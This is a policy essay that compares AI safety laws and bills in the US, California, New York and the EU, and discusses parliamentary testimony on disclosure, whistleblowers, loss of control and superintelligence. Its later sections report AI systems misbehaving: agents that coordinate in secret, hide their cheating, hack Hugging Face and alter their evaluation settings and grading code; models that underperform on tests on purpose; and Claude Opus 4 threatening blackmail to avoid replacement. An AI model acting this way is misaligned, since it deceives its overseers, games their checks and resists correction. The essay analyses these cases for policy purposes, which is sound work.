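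After several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release testing is still necessary but can't be the centre of oversight, which should shift towards staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

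The AI Act is better suited than the American bill to making that shift, because it requires developers to keep assessing and reducing serious risks for as long as a model is on the market. The main sanction under S. 2938 is the ban on release, which has no further effect once the model is out. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so the ban would not stop a developer from internally using a model it had never submitted for testing, although the daily fine for failing to take part would still apply.

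## Disclosure by developers: safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

A safety test helps the public only if somebody outside the company learns the result. In the early hearings, "transparency" mostly meant insight into how a system reached a decision. By September 2024, witnesses in Washington were using the word to mean a company's disclosure of its safety plans, tests and incidents, which is possible even when nobody understands the model.

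### What former insiders told the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from four former AI company insiders. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board and William Saunders had worked on its alignment team. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on safety teams at Meta.

In the transcript published by Hendrix, Toner said that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a board to approve launches, and that Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4.

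Hawley read Toner a passage from Sam Altman's testimony the year before, which said that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before each release. He asked whether this was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could be described that way, but asked "how much is enough?" A safety team might help to design a product from the start, or might receive it a couple of weeks before launch. A company could truthfully publish Altman's statement in either case, so a good disclosure law would have to make companies disclose which one applied.

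Saunders said OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed, and that anyone who refused would lose their shares. He wanted legal protection for people who report a risk to society as well as those who report a crime. Toner said this mattered because AI had so few rules that many worrying practices were legal, and existing whistleblower laws might not cover reports about them. Blumenthal restated her argument accurately and called it "a very important point".

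John Kennedy took transparency to mean something narrower. He asked Harris whether people should be told when they are dealing with a robot, and when Harris brought up watermarks and digital fingerprints, Kennedy called them all "forms of notice". Such notices would help a consumer recognise a fake picture but would not reveal how a company tests its models.

Toner recommended six measures, including disclosure rules, outside audits and whistleblower protection. Harris warned that lobbyists in California had persuaded legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, which made a duty voluntary.

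### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, for example, to publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk" before releasing a model large enough to be covered. This is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

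The framework must describe how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company has to follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

By the day of release, the company must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. The company can include all this in a "model card", a type of document that Mitchell and her colleagues at Google introduced. She told senators that a model card states a model's intended use and reports tests of how well it works for groups who might be treated unfairly. SB 53 requires the statement of intended use but not the tests.

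The company then has to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It also sends the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries cover models that S. 2938's ban on release would not.

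A company that breaks any of these rules, including its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, an amount the example company earns in about 26 minutes.

### How the bill shrank

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a stronger version of the bill. The committee's analyses show what changed before the final vote.

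| Subject | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Report every theft | Report a theft only if it results in death or injury |
| Outside testers | Publish how much access they had and what limits applied | Publish the extent of their involvement |
| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasons | No specific duty |
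| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who deal with critical safety risks |

The change on stolen weights is hard to defend. Saunders had warned senators about this danger, yet under the final law a developer would not have to report a theft until somebody had died or been injured. A foreign government that copied a model would have good reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process.

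The details about outside testers would have partly answered Toner's question. Under the July version, readers could have seen if one company gave its testers six months and another gave them five days. Now both companies can publish much the same summary.

The main duties in SB 53 kept the word "shall", which Harris had expected to be changed to "may". The bill was weakened through definitions and omissions instead. One duty became stricter. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their safety plans, and the enacted text also required them to "comply with" those plans.

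The committee's September analysis says the cuts were made "to address opposition concerns" but does not name the people who asked for them. The San Francisco Public Press article *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Senator Wiener's office had talks with TechNet, a trade group, and received "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which supported the bill. Wiener told the reporter he could not recall the details.

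The committee reconsidered the bill on 11 September 2025, six days after the amendments. In the CalMatters transcript, Wiener called the bill "very light touch" and listed several of the cuts to it, but not the cut to whistleblower protection. Diane Dixon, the vice-chair, asked whether people with bad intentions would care about following the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, replied that whistleblowers would help expose the risks and that their protection had been in the bill from the beginning. Nobody mentioned that the latest amendments had narrowed who qualified for that protection, although her committee's staff had listed the removal of contractors. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

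### Who can safely speak up

SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

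Developers must also tell these employees about their rights, through a notice at work or in writing each year. Mitchell had made a similar suggestion to senators, that companies explain whistleblowing to new employees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for both the channel and the notices.

A covered employee who reasonably believes that a model could help someone make a nerve agent can report it before anyone is hurt. The list of incidents involving death or injury determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. San Francisco Public Press makes the law sound weaker than it is by saying that staff have no protection until harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The protection is limited by the size of the danger, since a fault that might kill ten people is not a catastrophic risk.

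Everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law. This helps more than it did when Toner testified, because a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework. Any engineer there can report the company for skipping a test it promised in the framework, but may have nothing to report if the company never promised the test. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the whistleblower rules as a way to enforce the disclosure duties.

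Toner's argument also appears in an April 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, which quotes the bill's sponsors as writing that dangerous behaviour at AI companies "might not today be illegal". The sponsors may not have taken the argument from her. In June 2024 Saunders and other current and former AI company staff published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and an Assembly analysis of SB 1047 quoted it that month. SB 1047 also contained whistleblower protections before Toner spoke.

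SB 53 would have only partly helped Saunders. A developer can no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but the law does not protect criticism in the press or mention companies that take back shares.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Its co-sponsors included Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned the witnesses in September 2024. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and they could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. Workers could not sign these rights away. These terms are close to what Saunders asked for, but the bill has not become law.

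### New York and the federal challenge

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law, prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final text on 27 March 2026.

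That text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article, dropping the ban on release. It includes a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in a sentence almost identical to one in California's SB 53. New York therefore took the wording from California, so testimony to a New York committee is an unlikely source.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI lobbied Hochul to align the bill with California's. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had testified to Congress in 2016 and 2018, helped fund a political group that opposed the stronger version.

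New York's law adds to California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, a deadline CIO Dive reported when Hochul first signed the law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists additions on ownership disclosure and regulatory oversight. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, a power California's legislators had removed from their bill. But the final text cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

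New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which covers contractors and protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An engineer in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California, even though California's legislators wrote a special section for AI.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to sue states over such laws and threatening to withhold broadband funding. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York completed the RAISE Act three months later. Congress could still override both the RAISE Act and SB 53, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

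### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to the companies that build on them and to publish a summary of the content used in training. Mitchell had complained to senators that developers rarely analyse their data, and compared training a model to baking without knowing what each ingredient does. The summary partly addresses her complaint, but it does not explain how the data affects the model. SB 53 has no similar requirement, but a separate California law already requires some disclosure about training data.

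Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to test and secure them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The duty to reduce risk applies whatever the developer has promised, which is the main difference from the American laws.

The voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they have set in advance. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

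The public sees less of this than it would in California, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 and also protects contractors.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
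| Who sees the safety plan | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | Mainly the AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Duty to reduce risks | Only as the developer's framework provides | Only as the developer's framework provides | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
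| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

For the company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million.

### Is disclosure enough?

The practical case for disclosure is that companies can already do it. SB 53's findings state that the major developers publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly prevents them from quietly stopping. It also allows fines for some false statements, such as a large developer claiming to follow its framework when it knows it does not. In 2024, by contrast, Hawley could only ask a former board member whether Altman's account was true.

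Disclosure also gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later. The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 compared AI with the tobacco industry, whose companies hid what they knew about cancer. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so legislators who cannot yet say what makes a model safe can still require developers to share what they find.

But SB 53 sets no minimum standard. The committee's staff wrote that developers must only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can easily comply by promising little, and promising more exposes it to fines and whistleblowers, so a cautious lawyer would advise keeping the framework vague. The company can also weaken promises it finds inconvenient, provided it publishes its reasons.

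In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level of risk and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI said it had complied, because its framework called for those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

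The Midas Project could hold OpenAI to a promise only because OpenAI had published a framework. But the dispute was over what OpenAI meant by that document, which OpenAI can rewrite. A regulator could settle the dispute without deciding whether the model was safe to release. Under the RAISE Act's original ban, the model's safety would have been the central issue.

Evidence about incidents takes longer to become available. Companies' reports to California are exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries, which start in January 2027, will be anonymous. A summary could omit all of a year's model thefts if nobody was hurt.

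## Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Few enacted laws come so close to addressing what has most alarmed some witnesses, a machine that works against the people in charge of it. Legislators have discussed this idea as loss of control, scheming and superintelligence, and have often treated the three as one danger.

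Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Scheming means that a system deceives its designers or operators while pursuing a different aim. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence can each occur without the other two. The corridor robot's operator lost control of it when it disabled its stop button, but the robot had deceived nobody and could do nothing more than reach a goal. The models that deliberately failed Apollo Research's arithmetic test in 2024 were scheming, but the researchers could still read their answers and switch them off. The definition of superintelligence allows for a system that answers honestly and stops when told to, though nobody knows how to guarantee this.

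Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence would be much worse in combination. A scheming system of ordinary ability tends to make mistakes that somebody notices, but a far more capable one might make none, and its developers could lose control of it without finding out. But a law aimed only at the combination would miss the robot and any other fairly stupid system that nobody can stop.

### Stringer's "Terminator" question

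At the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016, Graham Stringer half apologised before asking what he called "the 'Terminator' question". He described Skynet, the film's weapons system, which becomes self-aware and decides it no longer wants human beings to look after it. He asked whether AI and robotics might get out of control in the same way, "even in the middle distance", and if not, why not.

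Rob Buckingham said that people who went too far "down the sci-fi route" would miss the important question, the effect on jobs and growth. Nick Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime", because nobody knew how to get there from the technology of the day.

Stringer pressed the point twice. Philip Nelson first said the future was hard to predict, then that using and regulating the technology properly would prevent such scenarios "right away". Stringer then turned to productivity figures. A few minutes later, Matt Warman set aside "the Skynet problem" to ask about job losses.

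Skynet is self-aware, hostile, heavily armed and beyond human control. Jennings gave a reasonable answer about an AI with all four traits, and nothing since has clearly refuted it. But Stringer had also asked the simpler question of whether AI could get out of control, which requires neither self-awareness nor hostility, and Jennings's answer to that held up for about ten years. Nelson's reply assumed that people would manage to regulate the technology well, but Stringer wanted to know what might happen if they lost control of it.

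### Altman's fear and Blumenthal's

On 16 May 2023, US Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a sentence that Sam Altman, a witness at the hearing, had written years earlier. It called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare in the long term".

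After Altman answered the question about jobs, Gary Marcus told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman had not said what was, and that they ought to find out. When invited to respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

Blumenthal was plainly wrong to suggest that a threat to humanity's existence meant a threat to jobs. His is one of the few misreadings that another witness corrected on the spot. The correction drew only a vague reply, since "quite wrong" could describe anything from election fraud to extinction. Altman later gave John Kennedy a more useful answer, with the example of a model copying itself to outside computers.

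By the July hearing, Blumenthal was describing superhuman AI that might decide on its own to develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply, and he said this was no longer science fiction. In June 2025, at a House committee hearing on competition with China, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question was better than Stringer's because she specified how the danger could arise and did not refer to the film.

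### A score out of ten

On 17 December 2025, according to the UK Parliament transcript, Sir Desmond Swayne told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by post. He said he had read only the introduction and had never heard of its lead author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. He asked the two witnesses how much superintelligent AI worried them on a scale of one to ten, given that the most fundamental human right is the right to life.

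Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered "Eleven". When Swayne asked about stocking up and building a bunker, Yampolskiy said that bunkers would not help and that the only chance was not to build superintelligence. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive and put himself at four or five, but said members should not let his five discourage them "from listening to the 11s".

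Yampolskiy later averaged the two scores to about eight, which he called wonderful. The number means very little, because a worry score mixes how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. Somebody who put the chance of human extinction at 1% could sensibly answer ten, since that chance amounts to about 690,000 expected deaths in the UK alone. A listener could take the same ten to mean that extinction is nearly certain.

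Lord Murray of Blidworth asked witnesses what they expected over the next ten years and how certain they were. Yampolskiy cited prediction-market forecasts of human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. He thought superintelligence was very likely soon afterwards through recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build better AI. He gave "that" a 90% chance without saying which step he meant. If he meant 90% for human-level AI and 90% for superintelligence once human-level AI exists, the chance of both would be 81%.

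Mollick said that in 2022, leading forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. This example is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something will not happen in anyone's lifetime. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence is near, because Mollick chose a forecast he knew had failed.

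When Murray asked how to stop superintelligence, Yampolskiy suggested a test that legislators could write into law. He said general systems need extremely varied training data, while a system for biology might need only DNA, so a regulator could tell the two kinds of research apart by their data. An inspector could check this fairly easily. But the test would also cover every ordinary chatbot, since they all learn from very varied data, and it would exclude the Evo models, which learned only from DNA but have designed working viruses. Yampolskiy said the approach would at best delay the problem.

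Lord Dholakia asked each witness for two recommendations to the government. Yampolskiy wanted it to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat and to ban its development, and to restart the research if anybody learned to control such a system indefinitely. Mollick wanted a fast-moving public body that kept up with the latest models, and investment in a few areas such as education. The chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, closed by returning to a comparison with the treaties on weapons of mass destruction and mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention.

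Scheming came up by name at the committee's next AI session, on 14 January 2026. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, listed worrying behaviours that included "sycophancy, deception, scheming", according to the UK Parliament transcript. Sycophancy means flattering the user. Alex Sobel called the introduction fantastic and asked about guardrails, human rights and international standards.

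Serban's answer divided the risks into four categories and grouped lying, deceiving and sycophancy together as unintended behaviour. The grouping is sensible for engineers, but it hides a difference that is important for legislators. A developer can measure sycophancy by showing a model bad poems and counting how many it praises. Scheming is harder to measure, because a scheming model may behave perfectly whenever it detects signs that it is being tested.

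### The agents of July 2026

Seven months after Swayne's question, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" in August 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

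Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and their coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. It says they were looking for answers to their assignment, while METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026) says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

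This was scheming by any ordinary definition, and the evidence was unusually good. Researchers normally have to infer an intention to deceive from what a model does, but these agents had written to one another about it. It was also a limited loss of control. People had stopped directing the agents, which is less serious than being unable to stop them. It did not involve superintelligence. The agents behaved more like the boat that circled for points than like Skynet, and were only trying to get a better view of the marking scheme.

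### S. 2938, phrase by phrase

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 about ten months before the break-in, so the incident is a fair test of the bill's definitions. The bill directs the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" in the most powerful models. Such incidents include a "loss-of-control scenario", "scheming behavior" and an attempt at either.

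Two everyday cases show how broad the wording is. In the first, a clinic tells the large model that books its appointments to leave 15 minutes between patients, but a bug makes it leave five. In the second, a user shows a chatbot a hopeless business plan, and the chatbot calls it brilliant even though its developer has told it to give honest opinions.

| Wording in S. 2938 | July 2026 agents | Booking fault | Flattering chatbot |
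|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves contrary to "instruction or programming" | Yes | Yes, contrary to instruction | Yes |
| Deviates from rules set by designers or operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alters rules or safety constraints without authorisation | Yes, in the case of the five agents | No | No |
| Operates beyond the intended scope | Yes | No | No |
| Pursues goals other than the intended ones | Yes | No | Arguably, if it seeks approval |
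| Subverts oversight or shutdown | Yes, oversight | No | No |
| Is otherwise unpredictable "so as to be harmful to humanity" | Doubtful | No | No |
| Scheming: acts to deceive designers or operators | Yes | No | Only if the user counts as an operator |

Any one of the first seven phrases is enough for a loss-of-control scenario. The booking fault meets two of them, so it counts as one even though a receptionist could fix it by switching the system off. The sixth phrase, on subverting oversight or shutdown, is closest to what researchers mean by loss of control, while the first two describe almost any error. The senators have kept the technical idea, but their definition covers so much else that the idea is hard to pick out.

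That breadth would distort the statistics. Suppose a model trivially breaks an instruction in 500 out of 10,000 test tasks and tries to disable its monitoring in one. The department would record 501 loss-of-control scenarios. If the developer then halved the trivial errors but attempts to disable monitoring rose to three, the total would fall to 253 and the model would look about twice as safe. The department could avoid this by reporting each phrase separately, which the bill allows but does not require.

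The definition of scheming is better. It correctly excludes the booking fault, and it excludes the chatbot unless "operators", which the bill does not define, includes customers. It drops the requirement that the system be pursuing a different aim, so it would cover a model that told its tester a white lie. That seems reasonable, since nobody has to prove the model's aim.

The bill also lists attempts to subvert shutdown mechanisms as a way of deceiving people, but an AI system can resist shutdown openly. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that in tests set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, which would have coerced the engineer without deceiving them. Yampolskiy mentioned blackmail, lying and escape attempts to the UK committee. Baroness Lawrence replied "That is scary stuff", and no member asked what the tests had involved.

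S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. It must work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives. It must match or exceed people in most domains or tasks. It must also "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly" get around human control. The definition therefore excludes a system that certainly could not escape human control, even if easily modified, however capable it is. But a developer would probably struggle to prove that its system is excluded, because the third characteristic is qualified by "potentially", "could" and "plausibly".

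The phrase about easy modification solves a problem that Eric Drexler had raised in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, which are separable. A definition that measured only current performance would exclude a new system that did badly at most jobs on Monday but could learn them all by Friday.

These faults would do limited harm, because the bill requires testing but does not forbid scheming or superintelligence. The department would give Congress options including "potential nationalization", and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

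SB 53, which is in force, is worded more narrowly. It requires a report on loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the break-in would probably not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under the clause on deception, because the test the agents were in concerned cybersecurity and was not designed to make them deceive anybody. It would be harder to decide whether cheating for a higher score showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that the stakes were trivial, and a regulator could reply that 700 agents had concealed a joint attack on another company.

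### The superintelligence ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a far stronger bill on 3 September 2026. Axios reported that the announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack. The bill aims to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", according to the press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

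*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives a definition of superintelligence with two alternative parts. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and does not mention control. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill introduced on 23 September refers to most domains or tasks instead of a broad range.

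That change matters because models may already meet the earlier wording. Mollick had told the UK committee about GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compared AI work with work by experienced professionals without knowing which was which. He said the experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work about 48% of the time, nearly matching the professionals, and a newer OpenAI model's work more than 70% of the time. The tasks came from many fields but, by his account, represented only about 5% of the US economy, so they arguably cover a broad range of work but far from most of it.

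MIRI uses a much stricter definition, AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities". That would exclude a system that outperformed everyone in all but one capacity. Legislators have good reason to prefer a looser definition, since a ban based on MIRI's would apply only after a machine had surpassed people at everything. President Trump has used the word more loosely still. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports him saying that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

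To act before superintelligence arrives, the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The ban would apply to a system that displays even one of them.

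Between them, Reason and Roll Call identify five:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or extra help, to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands, which is probably the sixth.

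The July agents hacked into computers and deceived humans, so the bill would have banned them on both grounds, before they attacked anyone. This is its main advantage over a law that applies only after an incident. The ban would not cover the booking fault, which has none of the traits, so in this case it is more precise than S. 2938.

The flattering chatbot is much harder to exclude. It told a person something false, and the trait, as Roll Call summarises it, has no exception for small lies or for deceiving customers instead of developers. A poker program also deceives people every time it bluffs. A court might exclude the poker program by holding that a listed trait counts only where it could lead to superintelligence. It could hardly exclude the chatbot on that ground, because the sponsors are worried about the large language models behind such products.

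The self-modification trait is similarly broad. A credit-scoring network that retrains itself each night on the latest repayments modifies its own functions but doesn't threaten humanity. Drexler argues in his report that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in recursive improvement and that automated research is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, a rapid succession of ever more capable systems. If he is right, the trait about AI research is the important one. S. 2938's definition of superintelligence relies on self-modification, and the bill mentions automated AI development only as a subject for a report to Congress.

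### Arguments over the ban

Reason mainly objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do instead of for harm it has done. The objection is serious because the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that they include up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Because the ban covers possession, a student who downloaded a model capable of hacking could also face penalties.

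The sponsors said in their press release that existing models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products. Casar has said that it would not pause all AI, and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Reason and Casar could both be right, but a hospital that relies on one of the leading models would want to know which of its tools would remain legal.

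Supporters reply that governments should not wait for harm when the danger might leave nobody able to respond. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Some employees of AI companies agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

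A superintelligent scheming system could presumably pass any test people set it, which strengthens their case. A regulator has to intervene while systems are still weak enough to be caught, so a list of earlier warning signs is sensible. But it does not follow that possessing a system with any one of those signs should be a crime.

Lord Alton's comparison with chemical weapons suggests a middle course. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas and also an ingredient of some inks. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits using it for weapons and requires factories that make more than a set amount to declare it and accept inspections. A law on AI precursors could similarly require registration and inspection of a model that can hack, and ban running it without specified safeguards. The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike a chemical, can be copied onto a memory stick.

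Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that shares the sponsors' concern, also wanted something "more measured". Others object that a pause in one country would only help its rivals. The bill would require the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department on an international ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once for systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set rules.

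Neither bill is law as of December 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and its record showed no further action by June 2026. The Associated Press described the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a UK bill also seeks a ban.

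The next American attempt may be narrower. Casar said on a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement could attract Republicans. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

A narrower bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement". Reason points out that the term appears only once in the Sanders and Casar bill, which never defines it, and that the words "greatly accelerate" are open to dispute. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. At that pace, what was previously a year's progress takes six months, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether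 that counts as "greatly" accelerating progress.

The practices a bill would have to distinguish also have no clear boundaries between them. An engineer may ask a model to fix a bug in some training code. A model may propose and run experiments while an engineer chooses among the results. Or a model may design its successor and start training it without anyone's approval. A ban on the first would stop ordinary programming. If a bill banned only the last, a developer could evade it by having a person rubber-stamp the model's decisions, the "human dummy" that Michael Osborne had described to MPs. A drafter could require a named person to approve each large training run and record the reasons. An inspector could at least check that this was done, but someone who approves everything the model proposes would also satisfy the rule.

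## How far testimony caused the wording of laws

Testimony may have had no influence on a law that follows it, because few witnesses are the only people making their argument. In December 2025 Roman Yampolskiy advised a UK parliamentary committee to ban superintelligence, and by the following September legislators in London and Washington were promoting bills to do so. But the sponsors could easily have taken the idea from the Future of Life Institute, which had published a statement calling for a prohibition two months before he spoke.

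### What large studies of hearings have found

Political scientists have studied who testifies, what members ask and how often governments accept a committee's advice. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They found that some types of witness offer much more analysis than others, and that a committee's partisan aims affect whom it invites. The second finding supports the suspicion that some testimony matches a later bill because the chair already wanted that bill.

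In a separate study, Park scored members' statements in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2017 for grandstanding, meaning speaking to send a political message instead of to learn something. Members with little power to legislate, such as those in the minority when one party controlled the whole government, grandstanded more, so a memorable exchange is a poor guide to what will reach a bill.

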